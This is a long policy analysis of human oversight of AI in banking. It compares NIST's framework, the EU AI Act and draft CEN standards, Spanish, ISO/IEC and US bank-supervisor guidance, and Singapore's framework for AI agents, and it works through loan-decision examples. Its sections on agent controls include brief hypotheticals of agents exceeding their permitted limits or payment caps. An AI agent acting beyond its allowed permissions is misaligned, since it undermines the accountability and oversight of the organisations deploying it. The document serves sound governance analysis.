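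Harm may arise when people avoid a useful system without good reason, or when they rely on it too much, attribute human qualities to it or become emotionally attached to it. Over-reliance includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should prompt doubt. NIST notes that automation bias can make other risks worse. For example, a false statement does more damage when the reader doesn't check it.

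At the bank, a generative model might summarise each application for the officer. The summaries are fluent and mostly accurate, but one omits a letter explaining a gap in employment. The officer reads only the summary and approves the refusal, and the bank records the case as reviewed by a person.

The Profile adds five actions under Govern 3.2. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, a newsletter article for directors, lawyers and insurers, lists their subjects as independent evaluation, organisational roles, acceptable use, user feedback and recourse, and threat modelling (working out in advance how things could go wrong). According to the article, these actions make oversight easier to test than a general promise of human review. An outsider can indeed check whether the bank commissioned an independent evaluation or wrote a policy on acceptable use. But the bank could complete all five actions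 and still not know whether its officers notice missing letters.

### The revision and the missing guidance

NIST has not yet published the framework revision that the White House ordered in July 2025. In slides for its advisory committee on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework under "Looking Ahead". NIST updated its AI programme page on 30 September but listed no new version, and none has appeared since. Several websites describe an "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST's site does not show one. The Playbook is due for an update after the framework.

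One of the cuts that the White House ordered, on diversity, equity and inclusion, affects human oversight, though none of them is aimed at it. Govern 3.2, which covers oversight roles, comes under a heading about workforce diversity, so NIST will have to rewrite or delete that heading and decide where oversight roles belong. The text of Govern 3.2 does not mention diversity, so it could stay unchanged.

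The planned profile for critical infrastructure is also unfinished. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives eight examples of AI systems with features that could make them more trustworthy. Two involve people: an optimisation system that alerts human supervisors when conditions deteriorate, and a compliance system that keeps a human in the loop. The others depend on technical safeguards such as tested guardrails, redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers. That emphasis makes sense for equipment that can fail faster than a person can react. But an alert is useful only if a supervisor is on duty, understands it and has time to act. The two-page note does not discuss these conditions, though the profile may.

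The most relevant missing document is guidance on how people and AI should work together. In the roadmap accompanying version 1.0, NIST listed this among its top priorities and planned to investigate how to configure human-AI teams to reduce harm. It also planned guidance on trade-offs between characteristics and on setting reasonable risk tolerances, two choices the framework leaves to organisations. The framework's main page lists none of the three. NIST warned in the roadmap that its involvement would depend partly on resources. Its slides from March 2026 mostly cover testing models, securing AI agents and developing standards, with no entry for human-AI teaming.

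### Flexibility and the lack of a minimum

There is a good case for letting organisations decide how much oversight to use. A rule that a person must approve each output would make no sense for video compression and would be unworkable for a system that screens thousands of card payments a minute. A lender with five employees cannot have a separate team monitor its model. A rule loose enough to suit all of them would require very little. Organisations also usually know more about their own systems than NIST does.

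However, NIST gives organisations so much freedom that following the framework is no evidence of adequate review. They may select among the Core's provisions, so a bank could leave out Map 3.5 and still truthfully claim to use the framework. Even a bank that adopted all seven provisions could do the work badly. It could, for example, give its officers an afternoon's training and three minutes per file, have an internal analyst confirm that they follow the procedure, and set its shutdown threshold at a default rate it has never come close to. It would then have defined, assessed and documented its oversight. It might have ignored much of the Playbook, but that is optional too. NIST does not specify how long a review should take, how many errors reviewers should catch or whether they must have the power to reject a recommendation.

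NIST could have set a minimum for high-stakes decisions only, asking organisations to give reviewers the authority to reject the system's output and to test before launch how many errors they catch. In the Playbook, it comes close to asking for such a test when it calls evaluating oversight vital in these settings. NIST could also use profiles to set different minimums for different sectors. The roadmap mentions lending as a possible subject for a profile, but the framework's main page does not list one.

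NIST relies heavily on documentation instead, and a written procedure can help hold an organisation to account. If the bank commits in its procedure to twenty minutes per file but the workload allows only four, an auditor or a refused applicant's lawyer can point to the difference. But this also gives a cautious bank a reason to commit to as little as possible. A procedure that says only "an officer reviews each application" is very hard to breach, and nothing in the seven provisions clearly rules it out.

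## Human oversight as a required safety control in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a safety feature of high-risk AI systems, much like the emergency stop on a factory machine. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, must supply those people. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants will need more than a written rule that an officer reviews each application. If the bank buys its model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both, and has both sets of duties.

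It is practical to start with the provider because a loan officer can't overrule a model if the software sends the refusal letter before she opens the file, and the bank may be unable to change software it has bought. But the provider doesn't know how many files she handles in a day, or how her manager reacts when she disagrees with the model. The Act therefore gives both the provider and the bank part of the work of oversight.

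### Oversight comes after better design

Article 9 obliges the provider to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. In the European Commission's edition of *Article 9*, current to 27 July 2026, the provider repeats four steps:

- Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
- Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
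- Evaluate any other risks that show up in data collected after launch.
- Adopt measures against the risks.

Article 9 covers harm to people, such as a loan refusal that discriminates against an applicant, but not the bank's own losses when a borrower defaults.

Article 9 also sets an order for the measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Suppose the loan model is often wrong about self-employed applicants. The company should first try to improve the model, perhaps by collecting more data on them. If errors remain, it could have the software send every self-employed applicant's file to an officer with a warning. It should also use the instructions to explain the weakness, and perhaps train the bank's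 staff.

Human oversight belongs mainly to the second step. Under Article 14, it is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The German engineering association VDE similarly calls oversight a "mandatory risk control" in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) and places it among the external controls. A provider should therefore fix a fault in the model even if a loan officer will look at every file. This may be the Act's most useful effect for loan officers, since it limits how much they have to make up for bad software.

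Article 9 of the AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If a bank gives its officers four minutes to review each file, the provider can warn against this but cannot hire more officers, so the bank has to address the problem.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must identify these measures before the system goes on sale, so a software company partly decides what the bank's officers will do. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the loan model.

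| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider might supply | How it could still fail at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A note that few recent immigrants appear in the training data, and a chart of refusals by district | The officer works through single files and never opens the chart |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A training exercise with deliberately wrong recommendations | The officer knows about the tendency and follows the model anyway |
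| Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons for each score, in plain words | The officer reads a score of 70 as a 70% chance of repayment, which it isn't |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A screen where the officer can enter a different decision | Her manager questions every override and no agreement |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A button that stops new recommendations and holds the open files | Nobody is free to decide those files by hand |

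Under the fourth ability, the system must let reviewers reject a recommendation, a point that NIST leaves open. But like NIST, the Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review or a number of errors that reviewers must catch.

Article 14 is mostly about what people are able to do, but an officer who is able to spot a bad recommendation may still miss it. The Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which would help a regulator act against a provider whose software raises 900 alerts an hour. Article 14 does not define "effectively", so the requirement would be harder to enforce when officers click through a well-designed screen without reading it.

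The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five because the Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. VDE's summary of the duty, "prevention of automation bias", overstates it. Experiments can test whether awareness changes what reviewers do.

### Two people for biometric matches

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing something like a face on camera with a database. If a stadium uses one to look for banned fans, it must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

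The word "separately" is important because a second check catches fewer errors if it relies on the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 1%. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always copies it, the figure stays at 10%. In practice, the figure would probably be somewhere in between, since a blurred photograph that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

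The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most harm in these fields, because it may lead to an arrest or count against someone's asylum claim. The exception isn't automatic, but it lets governments exempt their own authorities from the second check, which a stadium, for example, must still carry out.

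### Staffing the oversight

Article 26 requires the bank, as the deployer, to use the model according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to VDE, the article also requires the bank to check that the data it feeds into the model are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

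Of the Act's requirements for the people who oversee AI, authority and support are the most likely to change how a bank works. Officers whose bonuses depend on closing files have only formal authority. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file, although the Act does not say so. A regulator that took this view could require a bank to show that its officers' workload leaves enough time for review. NIST's framework is voluntary, so nobody can use it to require this.

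A separate duty to train staff became weaker in 2026. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to take measures to help staff develop it. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason. The change concerns staff in general, so a bank still needs competent, trained people to oversee its loan model.

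### Accuracy in one article, oversight in another

The Act covers human oversight in Article 14 and puts accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together in Article 15. It has no socio-technical class. NIST's scheme of March 2022 also grouped accuracy and robustness, as technical characteristics, but it sorted properties by how people could measure them, while the Act lists what a provider has to do. Human oversight is not one of NIST's seven characteristics. It appears in the framework's functions as work for the organisation, whereas in the Act it is also a requirement for the product.

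Accuracy also requires human judgement, which a provider could overlook because accuracy and oversight are covered in separate articles. The European Commission's edition of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and gives the Commission a role in developing ways to measure it. As with NIST's thresholds, someone must still decide what is appropriate for lending. Article 9 similarly calls for tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

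The separation also makes it easy to overlook how well the officer and the model perform together. One team may test the model's accuracy under Article 15 while another designs the officer's screen under Article 14. Article 9 requires the provider to consider how the measures for different requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance, so the teams have a reason to talk to each other. For example, a more complicated model might make fewer errors on its own, but officers might catch fewer of the remaining errors because they cannot follow its explanations.

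### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgement or how much risk is acceptable. A draft standard identifies who makes the judgement.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, companies will be able to use harmonised standards to demonstrate compliance. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and accepted for this purpose. It turns a general duty into specific steps, so its wording may affect a bank's daily work more than the Act's does.

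The standard on risk management is still a draft, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a proposed European standard). Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026), the provider must establish objective criteria and evaluate whether the residual risk is acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The contents list includes a management policy for setting the criteria, separate processes for individual and overall residual risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

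For example, the company selling the loan model might decide before testing that the model may wrongly refuse at most 30 in every 1,000 creditworthy applicants. If a test then finds 34, anyone can see that the model has failed. The criterion is objective in the sense that the company can't change the limit after seeing the result. But the company chose the limit by judgement, and it has a commercial reason to choose one that its model can meet. The applicants who bear the risk have no say in the limit, just as they have none under NIST's framework. The Act does at least require documentation that lets the authorities assess whether a system complies.

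Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder when the risk is to fundamental rights. Engineers have long experience deciding how often a machine may fail, but there is less agreement on how often a loan model may discriminate, and a company may be reluctant to write down any number above zero.

The draft also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in a way that could matter a good deal for oversight. Under this definition, misuse can be unintentional, and foreseeable human behaviour includes that of all types of relevant users. An officer who approves forty refusals in a row without opening the files is arguably misusing a model that the provider designed to aid her decision. Because this behaviour is foreseeable in a busy office, the provider would have to consider it as a risk when designing the system. The provider might, for instance, make the officer record a reason from the file before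 the software accepts her decision.

Clause 9 of the draft sets out a hierarchy of risk control, which ranks types of measure by preference. CEN-CENELEC's free sample ends before that clause, so only people with the full draft can see where human oversight ranks. Article 9 of the Act, the best public guide to that ranking, puts design first.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which came out in the summer of 2026. It was originally going to share a document with logging and transparency. By the time CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment on 28 May, Part 1 covered only logging, and oversight had moved to Part 3. The draft on risk management and older guides, including VDE's, still cite Part 1 for oversight.

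The German standards institute DIN publishes the contents list for free and sells the full draft from €105.20. The list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows which problems the draft covers but not how strict its requirements are. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British edition, describes the standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is written more for a software company that supplies an AI system than for a bank that uses one.

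Several clauses deal with whether a person could intervene at all. One covers the reaction timeframe, presumably the time between a warning and the harm. A loan officer may have days before a refusal letter goes out, while someone monitoring an instant-loan service has seconds. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as a system that screens card payments in a fraction of a second. A third covers "overload and conflict". For example, a loan officer overloaded with 200 files a day cannot review them properly, even with a well-designed screen.

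The draft divides oversight measures into three categories, which at the bank might look like this:

- Retrospective review: an auditor reads a sample of last month's refusals and reopens the wrong ones. This is useful only where the bank can still put things right.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the software calls a manager when refusals in one district double. It will miss any problem for which nobody thought to set an alert.
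- Continuous monitoring: someone watches the system's decisions as it makes them, as a human on the loop does.

None of these titles obviously describes an officer who must approve each file before the decision takes effect. The drafters may have meant to include such an officer under continuous monitoring, or they may share Baum and Laux's view that a person whose approval is part of making the decision is not overseeing it. If they share that view, a bank whose officers approve every file might need an extra form of oversight, such as an auditor who samples the officers' decisions.

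The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause goes beyond the wording of Article 14, because a test could show that officers who are well aware of the bias still give in to it. The two clauses together take up less than a page, so they are unlikely to contain a detailed test method. Biometric identification gets about two pages, with clauses on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

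The draft also has separate clauses for actions that Article 14 runs together. At the lending desk they are quite different:

- To disregard the output, the officer ignores the score and decides from the file.
- To override it, she replaces the model's refusal with an approval.
- To reverse it, she undoes a refusal that has already taken effect. This may come too late for an applicant who has lost a shop lease in the meantime.
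- To bring the system to a safe state, she stops it without causing further harm. A factory machine is usually safe when it stops moving, but a bank that stops its loan model may leave every applicant waiting.

The draft contains a clause on "limitations on residual risk" under measures that the deployer carries out. If the clause limits the risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's staff, it would support the order of measures in Article 9. In that case, a provider could not, for example, sell a poor loan model and tell the deployer's staff to check every result carefully.

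### The Spanish guideline at the lending desk

Until the standards are ready, some of the most practical official advice comes from Spain. Its AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), produced a non-binding guideline on human oversight as part of a pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guideline has two worked examples, an insulin pump and a system that proposes how much aid to grant a family. The second resembles the loan case because a public official examines each proposal and sets the final amount.

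For high-risk systems, AESIA usually prefers a human in the loop, who validates each action. A bank following this advice would have an officer decide every application. AESIA defines a human on the loop more narrowly than most writers do, as a person who intervenes after the system has acted and can reverse the result. It is much less keen on this arrangement because harm to someone's rights may be difficult to reverse. The deployer decides how much autonomy to give the system, and the provider builds the functions that each level needs.

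AESIA recommends human approval even when the number of actions is high. This is the weakest part of its advice, because people tend to approve actions without properly checking them when there are many to review. The guideline gives no maximum workload, so a bank would have to set its own or use the model for fewer decisions.

The officer also needs the right information. In the aid example, officials receive plain-language reports on how accurate the predictions have been, whether similar families get similar results and whether decisions comply with policy. Technical staff get the same information in technical terms. Families can learn why the system reached its result and what would have changed it. At the bank, a refused applicant might learn that the model would have recommended approval if she had owed €2,000 less. That explanation would also help the officer, who may know that the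 applicant has just paid off a debt of that size.

AESIA suggests testing for automation bias with a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. In this mode, the loan model might recommend refusing an applicant with a steady income and no debts. The officer should notice the mistake, mark it and enter the correct decision. The bank can then see which officers and which kinds of error need more attention.

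AESIA would allow this mode only in a test environment, because a planted error in the live system could cause a real one. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the results less reliable because testers cannot mix bad recommendations into the ordinary workload. Officers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do when busy with ordinary work. Like NIST, AESIA gives no pass mark.

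The system should also record the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. After six months, the bank could see that one officer had overruled the model in 60 of 2,000 cases and another in none. The second officer may have had easier files, or may not have been reading them. A manager could not tell which from the records alone, but could use them to decide whose cases to review.

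Like NIST, AESIA also wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan for the work that depends on it.

### Postponed duties and unfinished guidance

None of these duties applies to the bank yet. The Digital Omnibus, published in July 2026, postponed them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the two new dates. Lawmakers explained that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. They left the wording of Articles 9 and 14 unchanged.

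| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft of May 2026, sent out for comment |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft; DIN took comments until 7 October 2026 |
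| Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Draft |
| Commission guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements | None apparently published |

Some products may face lighter requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows a new provision that lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where other product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The provision does not cover the loan model, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of uses and is not a regulated product.

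The draft standards could still change substantially. ETUC's newsletter reports that a related draft on quality management failed its vote after an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. An international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was in its final ballot in February. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's draft guidelines on classification and on transparency, but these do not make up for the lack of finished standards, since a bank already knows that credit scoring is high-risk.

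The delay gives the bank about a year, but it may have to choose its software sooner. If it signs a contract now for a model it will still be using in December 2027, it needs to ask the provider for an override function, understandable reasons, a test mode and a way to stop the system. It will have to do this before anyone has decided what the standard will require of each.

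## Frameworks that put the organisation's accountability first

Some frameworks hold an organisation accountable for whatever its AI systems do, whether or not a person reviewed a particular output. They treat human review as one control among several, alongside limits on what a system may do, tests, monitoring and a way to switch it off. The organisation needs stronger controls where failure would do more harm. International standards, bank supervisors and Singapore's guidance on AI agents take this approach.

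NIST also lets organisations decide how much review they need, but nobody checks whether they follow its framework, whereas a certification auditor or a bank examiner can ask for evidence. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for listed uses such as credit scoring, but none of these frameworks does. Under these frameworks, a bank could therefore argue that its limits, tests and monitoring are strong enough for it to grant small loans without an officer reading each file.

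### The ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have four relevant documents:

- ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, is the only one of the four that leads to a certificate.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk. Dhiman describes it as an adaptation of ISO 31000, the general standard for managing an organisation's risks.
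- ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess a system's effects on people and society.
- ISO/IEC 42105 will give guidance on human oversight.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of standard 42001, puts the main duties on "top management", the people who direct the organisation and can delegate authority and provide resources. Its clauses cover leadership, competence, internal audit and the correction of failures, but human review does not appear in any clause heading. An auditor at the bank would look for records that loan officers are competent and a procedure for when something goes wrong. An annex adds 38 more specific controls. But Dhiman points out that the standard leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contract or law, so an auditor has no fixed error rate to hold the bank to.

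In a management system, the organisation looks at risk from its own side, and it considers the people its decisions affect mainly through the impact assessment that 42001 requires. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) recommends repeating that assessment throughout a system's life. The bank might record before launch that an applicant wrongly refused a loan can lose a shop lease, and revisit the point when it starts lending to a new kind of business.

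The oversight guide is the least finished. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is meant to apply to all types of organisation and to the whole life of a system. National standards bodies voted on the draft between 24 November 2025 and mid-February 2026, and ISO does not appear to have published the standard since. Once published, the guide will not carry the legal weight planned for the European draft on oversight.

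### The April 2026 guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors have more power than certification auditors because they can examine a bank without an invitation. US supervisors have guidance on model risk, the risk that a faulty or misused model leads a bank to lose money or make bad decisions. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance for the first time in 15 years. The new version is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

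The regulators' guidance on model risk covers traditional statistical and quantitative models, and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

Suppose a lender uses one model to score each applicant and a generative model to summarise the application for the lending officer. Under this exclusion, SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the summariser, even though a faulty summary can lead to a wrongful refusal as easily as a bad score can.

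The agencies still expect a bank to manage the summariser's risks. They wrote that the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything outside the guidance. *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, from the software company Cutover, takes this to mean that the principles of SR 26-2 still apply to agents. That goes too far, since the passage it quotes applies those principles only to the models that the guidance covers. The bank has to work out its own controls for the summariser, and may borrow any principles from SR 26-2 that it finds useful.

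The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* disagrees with the many commentators who thought the agencies were stepping back from generative AI. It also says that the old guidance dealt with the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises that failing to use models is a risk too. A bank that sends every application to an overworked officer may avoid some of the model's mistakes, but creditworthy applicants have to wait, and the officer makes mistakes too.

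That spring the OCC said only in general terms what it wanted for the excluded systems. In a report summarised in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), it supported a "measured approach" to generative AI and agents, with human oversight built into the workflow.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC was more specific in the examiner framework it published on 4 November. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says in a footnote that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, which matches its own use of the term "human in the loop".

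The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Purpose comes first, and Morrison Foerster explain that a bank may document what a system is for, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. Human review is therefore one of several items in the description, and some of the other limits it sets can prevent harm without anyone reading a file. For example, a summariser with no access to the payment system cannot send money to the wrong person, even if it misreads an application.

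An example shows the reasoning behind the OCC's comparison of a simple payment agent with a sophisticated drafting tool. Suppose a rule-based program pays any invoice that quotes a valid order number. A fraudster obtains 300 such numbers and submits an invoice for $2,000 against each. The program could pay out $600,000 before anyone looks at the account, and the bank might never recover it. A $10,000 daily cap would limit the program to five of these invoices a day. A much more capable model that drafts internal memos also makes mistakes, but a colleague reads each memo before acting on it.

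The OCC is right to say only that the simple agent "could" be riskier. If a drafted memo misstates the default rate and the risk committee changes the loan model's cut-off as a result, the mistake affects every later applicant. A bank that rates a drafting tool as low-risk should also find out how people use the drafts.

### Risk tiers and the level of human involvement

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster list consequences, reversibility and autonomy, which also guide the level of human involvement, as well as the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data and the breadth of the system's permissions. The bank may make this assessment before deployment and again after any material change. Higher-consequence uses may call for tighter limits on autonomy, more independent validation and more direct human oversight.

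The table applies these factors to three systems that a bank might have.

| System | What makes it risky | A sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A model that summarises loan applications | An omission can lead to a wrongful refusal, though the officer can still correct it | In the loop: the officer opens the original file before refusing anyone |
| An agent that updates customers' addresses | Most mistakes are easy to reverse, but a false address can send a bank card to a thief | On the loop for routine changes, with a person's approval if the customer also asks for a new card |
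| An agent that pays suppliers | Money is hard to recover once it has left | On the loop for small payments under a daily cap, in the loop for new suppliers and large sums |

In two of the three cases, a mixture of arrangements is best. If a bank used a single arrangement for everything its address agent does, staff would either waste time on thousands of harmless changes or miss the few that matter.

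One of the OCC's criteria could undermine the tiers. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the bank has handed the decision to the system) and the degree of human oversight. But the classification is also supposed to help determine how much oversight the system needs. A bank could require an officer to approve each payment a payment agent makes, assign the agent to a lower tier because of that approval, and then test it less because the tier is low. If the officer approves everything without looking, the bank has weakened its controls by relying on an ineffective review.

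A bank can avoid this by first classifying the system as if nobody reviewed its output. It can then give credit for human review, but only as much as it can justify with evidence, such as how many planted errors the officers catch.

### Who answers to the examiner

Someone has to be able to explain these choices for each system. Morrison Foerster report that the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, and give someone the authority to approve the system at important stages of its life cycle. Internal reports may cover incidents, exceptions to the controls and compensation for customers. An owner who receives those reports cannot easily claim that she didn't know the payment agent had exceeded its limits.

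Almost every suggestion in the framework contains "may" or "could". The OCC doesn't expect banks to use the document to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli still advises banks to prepare by documenting what each AI tool is allowed to do, which customer data it can reach and who can shut it down. He is most concerned about agents that can change account records or carry out transactions.

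State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most US banks are therefore more likely to face a state examiner's version of these questions than the OCC's.

### Why regulators questioned the human in the loop

The OCC keeps the human in the loop as one option, but officials elsewhere have questioned its value as a way of governing AI. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

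Scale is one reason to put the organisation's accountability first. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the FSB's consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, welcomed the FSB report's treatment of "the limits of human oversight at scale". For example, if a bank's system screens 3,000 card payments a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the bank would need 1,500 people checking at all times, and customers would have to wait at the till during the checks.

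IBM's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) concludes that people have to oversee fast agents by designing and enforcing the limits within which the agents work, rather than by approving each output. IBM sells software for managing AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. People then use their judgement mostly to choose limits, such as the daily cap on the payment agent.

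This kind of accountability works only if a particular person bears it. Britain already requires banks to assign senior managers personal responsibility for defined parts of the business, so the Bank of England has someone to question even when nobody reviewed the decision that went wrong.

### Singapore's approval points

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which combines limits on agents with human approval at selected points. Under its four parts, organisations should assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users behave responsibly.

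In the second part, an organisation decides at which points a person must approve an agent's work before it continues. The obvious candidates are high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting records. The framework warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check regularly whether their oversight works. It also asks them to divide responsibility clearly among their own staff and outside parties, such as the agent's supplier. The organisation remains answerable for what the agent does.

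Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to gather an applicant's documents, check her income, draft a decision and send the letter. The bank could let the agent do all of this alone, but require an officer to approve any refusal before it goes out. The officer could then correct a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant, without having to approve each request for a payslip.

An officer at the end of the process sees only what the earlier steps produced. If the agent took the applicant's income from an old payslip, the draft refusal will look consistent, because every later step relied on the wrong figure. The approval screen therefore needs to show the payslip as well as the draft. If it doesn't, the bank should add an earlier approval point, which would mean more interruptions.

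### How the frameworks divide their subject

These frameworks all divide their subject differently from NIST's March 2022 attempt, which separated technical from socio-technical characteristics.

| Framework | Separate technical and socio-technical characteristics? | How it arranges its subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | One list of concerns, with security and data quality next to fairness and transparency |
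| ISO/IEC 23894 | No | By steps in managing risk |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No | By effects on individuals, groups and society |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | No; its subject is human control and monitoring | Across the life of the system |
| SR 26-2 | No | By type of technology, with generative and agentic AI left out |
| OCC examiner framework | No | By purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance |
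| Singapore's agent framework | No, though technical controls and human accountability are separate parts | By what the organisation should do |

Singapore's framework comes closest to NIST's division, but it separates kinds of work, whereas NIST separated properties of the system. An engineer can build the payment cap and a manager can decide who approves payments above it, without either having to settle whether safety is a technical characteristic.

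Losing the division in NIST's first draft matters less when each system has a single owner. Under that draft, a bank might have left its loan model's accuracy to engineers and its fairness to someone else. A single owner is responsible for both, and has to explain the choice if making the model more accurate also makes it less fair. This arrangement fails if the owner understands only accuracy or only fairness.

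### Where nobody checks the case

Putting accountability first works well for the payment agent because the harm is mostly financial, the bank bears much of it, and a cap limits how much the agent can lose before someone checks. No person could limit losses as reliably by reading invoices at the speed the agent pays them.

Lending is harder, because no cap limits the harm to an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses. Suppose an instant-loan service refuses 4,000 people a month without human review, and 150 of them would have repaid. The bank has decided to tolerate up to 200 such refusals a month, so every report to the accountable executive shows the service within its limit. She has done everything the bank asked of her, even though nobody has looked at any of the 150 cases.

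The OCC's framework partly addresses this problem. Morrison Foerster note that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, and the effect on customers is one factor in classifying a system. But examiners adjust their work to how material a use of AI is, and a loss that closes someone's shop is tiny in a large bank's accounts. A bank that takes customer impact seriously would still rate the loan service as high-risk, but the framework does not require it to.

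Checking a sample would help the bank more than the applicants. Rereading 200 of the 4,000 refusals each month, at 20 minutes each, would take about 67 hours, less than half of one officer's time. Officers would find, on average, seven or eight of the 150 wrongful refusals. That could reveal a pattern, such as the model misreading the income of self-employed people, and fixing it would help later applicants. About 142 people would still be wrongly refused. Appeals could help those who ask for one, but many applicants have no way of knowing that the bank made a mistake.

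## The case against relying on human reviewers

All of these frameworks rely partly on people to review what an AI system produces. Critics doubt that people can do this well. They also argue that requiring human review can do harm, because an organisation that promises it can more easily justify a system it should have repaired or rejected.

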